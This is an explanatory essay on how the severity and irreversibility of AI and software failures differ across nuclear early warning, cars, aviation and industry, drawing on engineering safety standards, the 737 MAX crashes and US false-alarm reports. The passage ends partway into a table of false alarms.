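# Severity and Irreversibility of AI Failures in Nuclear Warning, Driving, Industry and Other Safety-Critical Domains

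## What makes one AI failure worse than another

The severity of an AI failure is the amount of harm it causes, measured in deaths, injuries, damage or lost function, regardless of how likely the failure was. Severity varies far more between fields than the underlying errors do. Software that labels camera or radar data will sometimes mislabel an object, which can lead to a dented bumper if the software runs in a parking assistant, or to a war if it runs in a missile warning centre. Anyone deciding where to use such software needs to know how much harm one wrong output can do, and how much of that harm people could still stop or repair.

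*Unintended nuclear war* (Bläsius and Siekmann, 2021) compares two mistakes. In the first, a Tesla's software classified a truck's tarpaulin as free road, and a serious accident followed. The loss was limited, and engineers learned from it and built a better classifier. In the second, which has not happened yet, a nuclear power's early-warning system (the satellites, radars and computers that watch for incoming missiles) reports an attack that does not exist. Following a policy known as launch on warning, the country fires its own missiles before the supposed attack lands. This counterstrike could kill billions of people, counting the nuclear winter afterward, and nobody could correct the mistake once the missiles were launched.

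Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Early-warning data are uncertain and incomplete, so whoever or whatever interprets them will sometimes report an attack that is not happening.
2. People can put up with mistakes in a new technology if the losses stay limited, if engineers can correct the fault afterwards, and if they can test the corrected version in realistic conditions.
3. A mistaken nuclear counterstrike meets none of these conditions.
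4. So the fact that trains and cars became safer through trial and error is no reason to let a computer make the final decision on a counterstrike.

Bläsius and Siekmann leave the second step largely implicit, but the comparison with the car depends on it. Their argument also supports more than a ban on machines, because the third step doesn't mention AI, and a human who misreads the same data in the same few minutes causes the same war. They accept this in a longer German article, *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (2021), which concludes that launching on warning is intolerable whether a person, a machine or some mixture of the two decides.

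Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could still help prevent escalation, provided that people understand the risks better. This is partly compatible with the previous position. A better classifier would usefully reduce the number of false alarms, but it would not limit the damage from one that got through.

### Three claims in one comparison

The contrast between the car and the counterstrike combines three claims, about the size of the loss, about correction and about testing. Often only one or two of them hold in a given case.

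One AI failure can be worse than another because it can kill more people. A car crash kills at most the people in and around a few vehicles, but nothing in the way a nuclear war works would reliably stop it before it killed everyone. Bläsius and Siekmann argue that a mistaken nuclear response would probably be massive, because past false alarms have included reports of mass attacks, and answering a mass attack with one or two warheads would make little sense. Most military errors are far smaller. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew that was expecting an American attack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. The loss was irreversible but limited to one aircraft.

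Whether a failure can be corrected is also a separate question from whether the system can be tested beforehand. A manufacturer can drop-test a parachute thousands of times in highly realistic conditions, but a jumper whose parachute fails has no second attempt. Early-warning systems cannot be tested as realistically, because nobody can stage a real mass attack in a real crisis, with officers who believe in it, and count how often the whole system gets the answer right. Bläsius and Siekmann go slightly too far when they write that engineers can test these systems only with simulation software, since the sensors can also observe real rocket launches and the crews can hold drills.

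Testing and correction matter because they bring a risk down over time. In *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*, a review of a book on AI and war that Bläsius published in February 2026, Marischka (2026) quotes Bläsius's claim that an event whose probability stays above zero permanently will certainly happen, and only the timing is unknown. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is *p* in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1 percent, that is 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years, and it approaches certainty as *n* grows.

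An event becomes almost certain in the long run if its yearly risk stays above some fixed floor, but merely staying above zero is not enough. A risk that starts at 1 percent and halves every year never reaches zero, yet the chance that the event ever happens is just under 2 percent. The long-run danger therefore depends on whether the risk keeps shrinking. Carmakers have a steady supply of accidents to learn from, while nuclear powers have only near misses, meaning failures that somebody caught or that by luck did no harm.

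### From a wrong label to a harm

A component error is a wrong output from one part of a system, such as a mislabelled object. A system failure occurs when the whole system, including the people in it, does something harmful or fails to do its job. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, describes how one can lead to the other, although it already calls a wrong output a failure of the component. A fault, such as a bug, lies dormant until some input activates it. It then produces an error inside one component, and the error may spread to others. The system fails only if the error reaches the service the system delivers. Many errors never get that far, because another component catches them or because nothing uses the wrong value. When a system does fail, its failure acts as a fault in every other system that relies on it, and the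 sequence can begin again there.

A hypothetical classifier reports whether an image shows an object where none should be, and it gets one image in 100,000 wrong.

An AI system that inspects 50,000 packets a day in a biscuit factory, with an error rate of one in 100,000, makes a mistake every other day on average. A false alarm, a warning of something that is not happening, sends a good packet to the bin. A missed detection, the absence of a warning when something is happening, lets a stray bolt through, and somebody may break a tooth if the metal detector at the end of the line also fails.

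The same classifier in a car processes ten images a second and so gets one wrong about every three hours of driving. Hardly any of these mistakes matter, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later and the software can wait for several to agree. But this protection works only if the errors are independent. A pale tarpaulin in low sun can get the same wrong label in thirty images in a row, and in those three seconds a car at motorway speed travels about a hundred metres. Avizienis and colleagues note that faults with a common cause tend to produce similar errors, and a vote among images is useless when most of them have the same error. In a car, a missed detection is more dangerous than a false alarm, which makes the car brake for no reason and occasionally causes a rear-end collision.

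In the third setting, the classifier checks a satellite image for missile launches every ten seconds and errs about once in twelve days. A false alarm is the worse mistake here because it can start a war when no one has attacked. A missed detection need not cost a country its ability to respond, since deterrence, as Bläsius and Siekmann explain, rests on the idea that a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still have the time and weapons for a devastating reply. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground will see this differently, which is why launch on warning exists. Other sensors, a duty officer, that officer's superiors and a head of state stand between a false alarm and a launch, and people have stopped the process before. In 1983 a Soviet officer judged a reported American attack to be false. But this safeguard is weaker than it looks, because an automatic verdict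 often rests on hundreds of features, and Bläsius and Siekmann argue that people with only a few minutes cannot check it and can mostly only believe it.

The error rate was the same in all three places and was a poor guide to the danger. Designers can also trade one kind of error for the other by moving the classifier's threshold. Lowering it catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. Marischka follows this trade-off from sorting pictures of cats and dogs, where a mistake is fairly harmless, to welfare-fraud checks, where a false positive can threaten someone's livelihood, and to military targeting, where it kills. To set the threshold sensibly, designers need to know which mistake is worse in that setting.

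### What "irreversible" leaves open

"Reversible" can describe an action, a harm or the use of a system, and in the same accident some of these are often reversible while others are not.

A *reversible action* is one that somebody can stop or call back before it does harm. An email held in the outbox for thirty seconds is reversible until it is sent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, covers nearly a million actions by AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to act on a user's behalf. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The low percentage suggests that irreversible actions are rare, but it is a poor guide to their severity, because most emails that nobody can recall do no harm.

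A *reversible harm* is one that people can repair or make good afterwards, such as a dented bumper. The legal scholar Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs or when whatever can be done is not enough, which is always true of death.

A *reversible deployment* is one in which the makers or operators can halt, recall or correct the system after a failure to prevent another. For example, recalling a kettle model that catches fire prevents more fires, though it doesn't undo the damage already done.

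Suppose the car that mistook the tarpaulin for free road had killed its driver. Until shortly before the impact, someone could have reversed the action by braking. The harm would be permanent, but engineers could still reverse the deployment by changing the software in every other car. After a mistaken nuclear launch, all three are irreversible or nearly so: nobody can recall the missiles or revive the dead, and there may be no functioning state left to revise the warning system. When Bläsius and Siekmann write that a false counterstrike leaves no chance for correction, they mainly mean the action, but the launch differs most from the car crash in whether the deployment can be reversed.

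A road death is as irreversible as a death in a war, so it is wrong to call nuclear war irreversible and traffic accidents reversible when the subject is the harm. Any use of the word "irreversible" has to specify what cannot be undone. Otherwise, as Sunstein (2008) shows in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes it. Because time runs one way, even an afternoon spent playing tennis cannot be recovered. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. In Sunstein's view, permanence in this sense mainly makes an already serious harm worse.

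European law has the same problem. Article 7 of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, including whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Under the same article, no outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easily reversible. The rule is defensible, but it puts a sprained wrist and a destroyed city in the same category. The Commission has to distinguish them by another criterion in the article, the intensity of the harm and the number of people it can affect.

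### Questions to ask of any failure

Five questions cover most of what makes one AI failure worse than another, and they apply to hospitals and power grids as much as to missile warning centres.

The severity of an AI failure depends partly on how many people it can kill, counting the harm from every copy of the system that shares the flaw. A million cars with the same software can all fail when they encounter a similar tarpaulin. The harm should also be weighed against the benefit the service provides when it works. Avizienis and colleagues call a failure minor if the harm and benefit are of similar size, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater or beyond comparison.

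The severity of an AI failure depends partly on how long people have to intervene. A driver may have a second or two, and a nuclear warning crew a few minutes. Those minutes help only if somebody has the information to see that the output is wrong and the authority to act on it.

**Is there a safe state?** A safe state is a condition the system can fall back to in which the danger is gone, such as a stopped machine. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip manufacturer Microchip, defines it more cautiously as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. On a biscuit production line, the button is enough. A self-driving car that switches off in the fast lane increases the danger. *What Is Automotive Functional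 Safety?*, from the car-parts supplier Aptiv, notes that such a car may need a backup system to take over until it has stopped safely on the shoulder. In a nuclear warning centre, waiting is safe if the alarm is false, but the officers do not know whether it is, and there is no safe state to return to after a launch.

**Secondary effects** are harms caused by the initial harm, such as famine after a nuclear war or deaths during a blackout. They can be greater than the initial harm, and they often fall on people who had nothing to do with the system that failed.

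**A failure is worse when nobody can correct the system afterwards.** Correcting it requires someone to notice the failure, find its cause and fix every copy that shares it. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, compares a false missile warning to a doctor's misdiagnosis. In both cases, experts misread ambiguous signs under time pressure, sometimes with drastic results. But a hospital that discovers a misdiagnosis can change its practice before the next patient arrives, while a false missile warning may leave no chance to correct the system.

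## How engineers rate the severity of a failure

Engineers rate severity during a hazard analysis, a search through a design for the ways it could hurt someone. They work out what can go wrong, what harm would follow, and how rare that harm must be for the design to be acceptable. The severity rating determines how much effort the rest of the analysis gets. A failure in a low class may get a short review, while one in the top class needs backups, calculations and extensive testing. If the rating is too low, engineers may never do the work that would have exposed the mistake.

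Engineers use four methods for much of their search for what could go wrong. An airliner's automatic brakes can illustrate all four. The pilots arm the system before landing, and a computer applies the wheel brakes once its sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground.

### Finding the failures

In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst lists every component and each way it can fail, then traces each failure up to its effect on the aircraft. If a wheel-speed sensor sticks at zero, the computer has no evidence that the wheels are turning, so it does not brake and the aircraft needs more runway. The analyst rates the severity of that effect and notes whether anyone would notice the fault beforehand. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner makers, doing this for every part of a modern microcircuit is impractical.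 Analysts instead list the functions that can fail and use pessimistic assumptions to make up for the lost detail.

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the accident at the top, such as "aircraft runs off the end of the runway", and works out which failures, alone or together, would cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two independent failures if both must happen at once, and adds them to get an approximate total if either is enough. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of failures that are sufficient for the accident. If one of these combinations contains only one failure, a single broken part can cause the accident.

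The FAA gives an example in which a catastrophe requires two failures. The first, a part breaking during a flight of two and a half hours, has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second, a hidden fault that can persist undetected for 1,000 hours, has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. The design fails the FAA's test even though the combined probability is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, because the hidden fault is present more than one time in a thousand, and while it is present, one more failure would be catastrophic.

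An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches at each point where something could still prevent harm. In an invented example, an aircraft's automatic brakes fail to engage on one landing in 100,000. The pilots apply the manual brakes too late in one in 100 of those cases, and in one in ten of those late responses the runway is too short to absorb the delay. Multiplying these rates gives one runway overrun in 100 million landings. The tree also shows that the same component failure can lead to outcomes of different severity, since nearly all of these brake failures end in nothing worse than a long landing.

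These multiplications are valid only if the failures are independent. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered this system. An event tree that treated the battery and smoke-system failures as independent would have made the aircraft look much safer than it was.

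Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly for accidents in which nothing breaks. The STPA handbook describes a Tupolev aircraft that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the protective logic kept the thrust reversers shut, as its designers intended. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft. The pilots assumed that they had opened as usual and applied high engine power, which normally helped the aircraft stop sooner. With the reversers shut, it drove the aircraft forward into a motorway embankment.

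STPA has four steps:

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. "The aircraft does not slow down enough after landing" is one.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. Here the pilots control the brake computer and the computer controls the brakes.
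3. They ask when each command would be unsafe. The computer might not brake after landing, or might brake during take-off. It might brake too late, or stop braking too soon.
4. They look for reasons why this could happen, including misleading sensor data, a missing requirement, a pilot's mistaken belief and, among the rest, a broken part.

This makes STPA a good fit for AI, since a classifier that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle is not broken in the ordinary sense. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that the older methods found, plus others, and at lower cost. They advocate the method, and the evidence they cite is presentations at MIT's workshops on it, so I would not put much weight on "every". But the examples show a gap in the older methods.

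STPA produces no probabilities, so a team with 200 unsafe commands can rank them by the losses they lead to, but not by how likely they are. It deliberately assumes the worst case, and an unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. The method is still established enough to have a standard, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). The MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) lists an appendix on combining STPA with estimates of risk.

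### Four ways to rate the harm

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four severity classes. A failure is *catastrophic* if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is *critical* if the worst outcome is a permanent partial disability, the hospitalization of at least three people, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million. *Marginal* covers lost working days and moderate, reversible environmental damage, and *negligible* covers anything less. A fuel spill that permanently ruins a wetland therefore ranks above one that can be cleaned up. Analysts combine the severity class with a probability level to determine how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

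In aviation, the FAA limits how often each class of failure may occur. *Minor* failures, such as those that slightly increase the crew's workload, may occur up to about once in 1,000 flight hours. *Major* failures significantly reduce safety margins and may injure passengers, and are limited to about one in 100,000 hours. *Hazardous* failures can leave the crew unable to do their job properly, or kill or seriously injure a small number of other people, and are limited to about one in 10 million hours. *Catastrophic* failures cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and must occur less than about once in a billion hours. No single failure, however improbable, must be able to cause a catastrophic one.

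According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion limit comes from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. In a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, one failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.3 times on average over the fleet's life, and a hundred such conditions would occur 30 times in total. The FAA does not treat these numbers as accident targets, and it does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

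ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in cars, rates a hazard by combining its severity with exposure (how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm). It leaves out the probability of the fault itself. The resulting level, from A to D, determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the relevant parts.

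Engineers use IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, to work out how much a protective device must reduce a risk. Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which corresponds to safety integrity level 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. The standard has no severity scale that all industries must use. According to the scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a page on the draft third edition from the British standards body BSI, the sector concerned chooses the level for a particular application.

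| Standard | Top severity class | What the rating determines | Current edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, military systems | A death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million | Who must accept the risk | 2012, with changes from 2023 |
| AC 25.1309-1B, airliners | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | The permitted rate per flight hour | 2024 |
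| ISO 26262, cars | Death, or injuries that the victim may not survive | The rigour of development, from A to D | 2018 |
| IEC 61508, industrial electronics | Depends on the sector and method | The required reliability of the protection, from 1 to 4 | 2010 |

Two of these standards will soon change. Voting on Part 5 of the new IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028 for the third edition of ISO 26262. The military standard, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is still listed as active.

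The four scales cover only some kinds of reversibility. Controllability in ISO 26262 roughly measures whether people can still reverse the action. Under the military standard, severity depends partly on whether environmental harm is reversible and whether a disability is permanent. None of the four has a severity class for whether the maker can recall the system before it fails again.

### A braking error in a car

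Suppose a fault in a car's emergency-braking computer makes it report an obstacle on an empty stretch of motorway, and the car brakes as hard as it can from 120 kilometres an hour. An analyst following ISO 26262 makes three judgements about this failure.

Severity ratings run from S0 (no injuries) to S3, which includes death. A following car or lorry could hit the braking car at high speed, so this failure is rated S3.

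Exposure is rated from E0 to E4, and E4 means that the situation makes up more than a tenth of the car's operating time. Many owners spend more than that share of their driving time on motorways, so the analyst rates motorway driving E4.

Controllability is rated from C0 to C3. The driver of the braking car can do little, so the outcome depends mostly on the driver behind. If fewer than 90 percent of drivers would avoid the crash, the rating is C3.

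The standard has a table that converts the three ratings into a level, but when none of them is zero, adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Here the ratings add up to 10 (3 + 4 + 3), so the error gets level D, the strictest.

Another analyst could rate the same car differently without making an obvious mistake. The braking is dangerous mainly when somebody is following closely. If somebody is following closely for 5 percent of driving time, exposure falls to E3 and the level to C. If tests also suggest that 92 percent of the drivers behind would react in time, controllability becomes C2 and the level falls further, to B.

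The manufacturer can also change the car, for instance by adding a simple limiter that cuts off unexpected braking after a fraction of a second. If the worst plausible result is then a light or moderate injury, severity drops to S1, and with E4 and C3 the level is B. This rating depends on the limiter working, so the limiter itself has to meet level D. The strict requirement now applies to a simple part instead of a complicated one, and engineers often can't do better than that.

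ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a corrupted memory cell. A companion standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases where the computer works as designed but still makes a dangerous mistake, such as taking the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. Either kind of failure can make the car brake suddenly and put the driver behind in the same danger.

### Limits for accidents that kill many

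Neither the car standard nor the aviation guidance sets a stricter limit for a failure that kills 300 people than for one that kills three. Regulators of chemical plants make this distinction with a curve of frequency against number of deaths. For each number *N*, the analyst adds up the yearly frequencies of all accidents that could kill *N* or more people and plots the total. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and the plant's curve should stay below it.

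*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the main policy document of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one point on such a limit. HSE regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. The figure began as a political judgement by ministers that the risk from a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after improvements, and it later became a general criterion.

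One point does not make a line. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, the regulator told its inspectors to assume a slope of −1 on a chart with logarithmic axes. In symbols, the highest tolerable frequency is

F(N) = 0.01 / N per year,

so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. The limit is one in 1,000 years for ten or more deaths and one in 50,000 years for 500 or more. Along this line, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people contribute the same expected number of deaths per year as accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000. The limit gets stricter with size, but a death in a large accident counts for no more than a death in a small one.

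Some regulators want extra weight given to accidents that kill many people at once. Dutch planners have used a limit line with a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less frequent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was sceptical of building this extra weight into the mathematics and preferred inspectors to look at the expected number of deaths. However, British operators must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that this judgement should take into account the prospect of many people dying at once.

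HSE limits the criterion to major industrial installations and warns that it may not even be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so it does not support extending the line to nuclear war. HSE also notes that there are no agreed weights for some of the things people fear most, including irreversible effects on future generations. If the line were extended to a billion deaths, it would give one event in 100 billion years, or about seven times the age of the universe, so a proportional rule would require far more than a military could demonstrate.

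### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows the practical effect a severity rating can have. Its automated software acted on one wrong input, with people as the intended safeguard. Many AI systems have the same arrangement, though this was not an AI failure, because the software followed fixed rules and contained no machine learning.

Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used data from only one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down, and could push it down again after the pilots corrected it.

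Boeing's analysts considered unintended activation and rated it major in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. The FAA's current table permits major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. The rating also determines whether a design can rely on a single sensor, since no single failure may be catastrophic.

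Boeing had not fairly tested the assumption about the pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. A real failure also set off several other warnings, which competed for the pilots' attention. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee. Boeing later increased the amount MCAS could move the stabiliser per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not change the severity rating.

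On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. In both cases, one faulty sensor reading had activated MCAS repeatedly.

A failure mode analysis could easily have listed this sensor fault, but the problem was the severity class that the analysts gave it. Analysts using STPA would probably have handled the rating better. "Nose-down command while the nose is not too high" is a textbook unsafe control action, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to remove such a command from the list on the assumption that pilots will cope. Boeing's managers might still not have accepted the cost of acting on it.

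The deaths were irreversible, but regulators could have reversed the deployment by grounding the fleet after the first crash. According to the House committee, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that without a fix, the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators around the world grounded it only after the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded until November 2020. The revised software compares readings from two sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column.

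Congress responded with a law in 2020 that led the FAA to change its guidance. The 2024 edition puts more emphasis on clearly documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. That addresses the specific mistake fairly well, although a documented assumption can still be wrong.

### When the top class has no ceiling

The top category on each of these scales has no upper limit. Under MIL-STD-882E, a fatal forklift accident and a failure that kills a million people are both rated catastrophic. In ISO 26262, S3 covers both a single death and the deaths of everyone on a coach. This is a large omission if severity ratings are meant to help people compare dangers.

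Engineers can reasonably reply that each scale belongs to a field where the system itself limits the harm. An aircraft fault, for example, can kill the people on board and some on the ground, so an additional class for a million deaths would stay empty. The top class also requires about the most that engineers know how to do, so a higher one might change little besides the label.

Separate rules exist for larger possible harms. An example method in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has different categories for one death, several deaths and very many deaths. For nuclear weapons, the US military uses a numerical limit rather than relying on the word "catastrophic". Since 1968, its design criteria have required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. These criteria apply to the warhead and do not limit how often a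 warning system may falsely report an attack.

The reply holds for the failure of a single machine but not for a correlated failure, in which a shared flaw makes many copies fail together. If one software update made thousands of cars brake on the same morning, engineers using the standard would still rate the hazard as S3 with level D. A curve of frequency against deaths could represent such an event, but only if the analyst treated the whole fleet as the system.

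### Risk matrices that rank wrongly

Many organisations combine severity and probability in a risk matrix, a grid whose cells carry labels such as "high" or "medium". The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it sometimes gives the larger risk the lower rank.

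The matrix in MIL-STD-882E can do this, as two invented hazards show, using the money thresholds and sample probability bands from 2012:

- Hazard A would cost $9 million and has a probability of 0.0009 over the life of the equipment. The matrix treats it as critical and remote, which gives a *medium* risk. The expected loss is $8,100.
- Hazard B would cost $1 million and has a probability of 0.001. It is critical and occasional, which gives a *serious* risk. The expected loss is $1,000.

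The hazard with an eighth of the expected loss gets the higher rank. This happens because each cell covers a wide range, so two hazards on either side of a boundary in one dimension can differ far more in the other without that difference affecting their labels. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random when severity and frequency are negatively correlated, as they often are in practice, since large accidents tend to be rarer than small ones.

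Defenders of the matrix can point out that it is a quick way to sort a long list before a team studies the serious items in detail, and that nobody should use it for close comparisons. Cox also set out conditions that a better-designed grid can meet, which at least prevent a high-rated risk from being smaller than a low-rated one. The exact expected losses that reveal the matrix's errors are also often unavailable, because nobody knows whether the probability is 0.0009 or 0.001.

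This is a reasonable defence of matrices as a first sort, but it doesn't refute Cox's main point that a project that spends its safety budget in the order of the labels may spend it badly. The aviation table has less of this problem because engineers use it to check each failure against a limit rather than to rank failures. The last part of the defence is also an argument against using the matrix for AI, because choosing a column requires a probability that nobody knows.

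### Failure rates and machine learning

The lack of a known failure rate is a problem for software in general. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours of testing is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below λ, a tester needs about 3/λ hours without a failure. For the aviation limit of one failure per billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand units tested continuously would still need more than three centuries. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. Faster computers can shorten the testing by simulating hours of operation, but only if the simulated hours resemble real ones.

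The standards avoid this problem by regulating how people write software. They set numerical targets for hardware because engineers can measure how fast it wears out. For ordinary software, they require reviews, tests and documentation, with stricter requirements where a failure would be more severe. The FAA likewise limits its probability figures to causes that are statistically controllable. Under MIL-STD-882E, the work required depends on how much control the software has over dangerous hardware, and it must be most thorough where the software acts alone and nobody can intervene.

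Machine learning undermines this solution too. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code back to the requirement it implements, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and usually no particular part of it says "brake for pedestrians". So engineers can't read the design in the usual way, and they can't establish a failure rate in advance either.

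The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, advised against using AI to correct faults except at the lowest safety level. The draft third edition is more permissive and sorts AI technology into three classes, which the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 introduced in 2024. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can close the gap. For Class III, nobody has identified sufficient methods. According to BSI, the draft applies to Class I software as it stands, and to Class II software with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it offers a safety level only for the hardware that runs the software.

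This is an honest way to draw the boundary, but much depends on which class a given neural network falls into. The new edition gives little guidance on that. According to the IEC, its requirements on AI, human factors and security cover only the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers readers to outside guidance for the rest.

Carmakers have had separate guidance on AI since December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, testing, monitoring after sale, and the overall safety argument that a manufacturer must make. The main standard, ISO 26262, has not yet been updated to cover AI. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) named AI among the topics that the next edition needs to cover.

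Engineers often address this by surrounding the network with something simpler, like the limiter in the braking example. If a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and an independent check misses one such error in 10,000, the combination fails once in 100 million hours. Testers can establish each of the first two rates in a realistic amount of time. But they also need evidence that the check is independent, because low sun that confuses a camera network may also confuse a simpler camera-based check. Some judgements have no simpler check. A limiter can stop a car from braking too long for no reason, but it cannot determine whether a shape at the roadside is a child. For such judgements, manufacturers have to rely on testing, monitoring on the road, and the ability to correct every car when the network's judgement turns out to be wrong.

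## False missile alarms and AI in nuclear early warning

Nuclear early-warning systems have never faced a real attack, but they have produced false alarms. U.S. officials investigated several of these in detail, and their reports are the best evidence on how a wrong output gets through such a system, who stops it, and what AI might improve or make worse.

### From launch to decision

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American warning system of the time. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, a natural event that fooled the satellites would probably not fool the radars. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD),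 an American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup command post and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to these posts.

Officers at the posts then confer at up to three levels. Duty officers hold a *missile display conference* to work out what a detection means. If NORAD's commander thinks it could be a threat, a *threat assessment conference* brings in senior officers and starts precautions to protect bombers and command aircraft. A *missile attack conference* would bring in the president, but nobody had ever called one by the time the senators reported.

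An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a study of declassified documents, satellites give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, while the northern radars of the 1960s gave about 15. Officers who wait for radar to confirm a satellite warning therefore use up roughly half the flight time. The president then has three to seven minutes to decide, and the order takes a few more to reach the launch crews. For missiles launched from submarines near the coast, one early radar network gave only three to seven minutes of warning.

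Most steps taken in those minutes can be reversed. Bomber crews can start their engines and shut them down, and a bomber in the air can turn back, but nobody can recall a launched missile. The US military fits its test missiles with a device that can destroy them in flight, but doesn't put it on armed missiles, partly for fear that an enemy could trigger it.

A country that launches on warning takes an irreversible step before the first explosion. The policy mainly protects weapons in known places, such as missiles in silos. A government can wait to launch missiles from a hidden submarine, and if it waits for an explosion, it has evidence that a faulty chip can't produce. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that a country without silo missiles would have less to fear from a mistaken warning.

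### Four false alarms

| Alarm | Component error | What caught it | Time taken |
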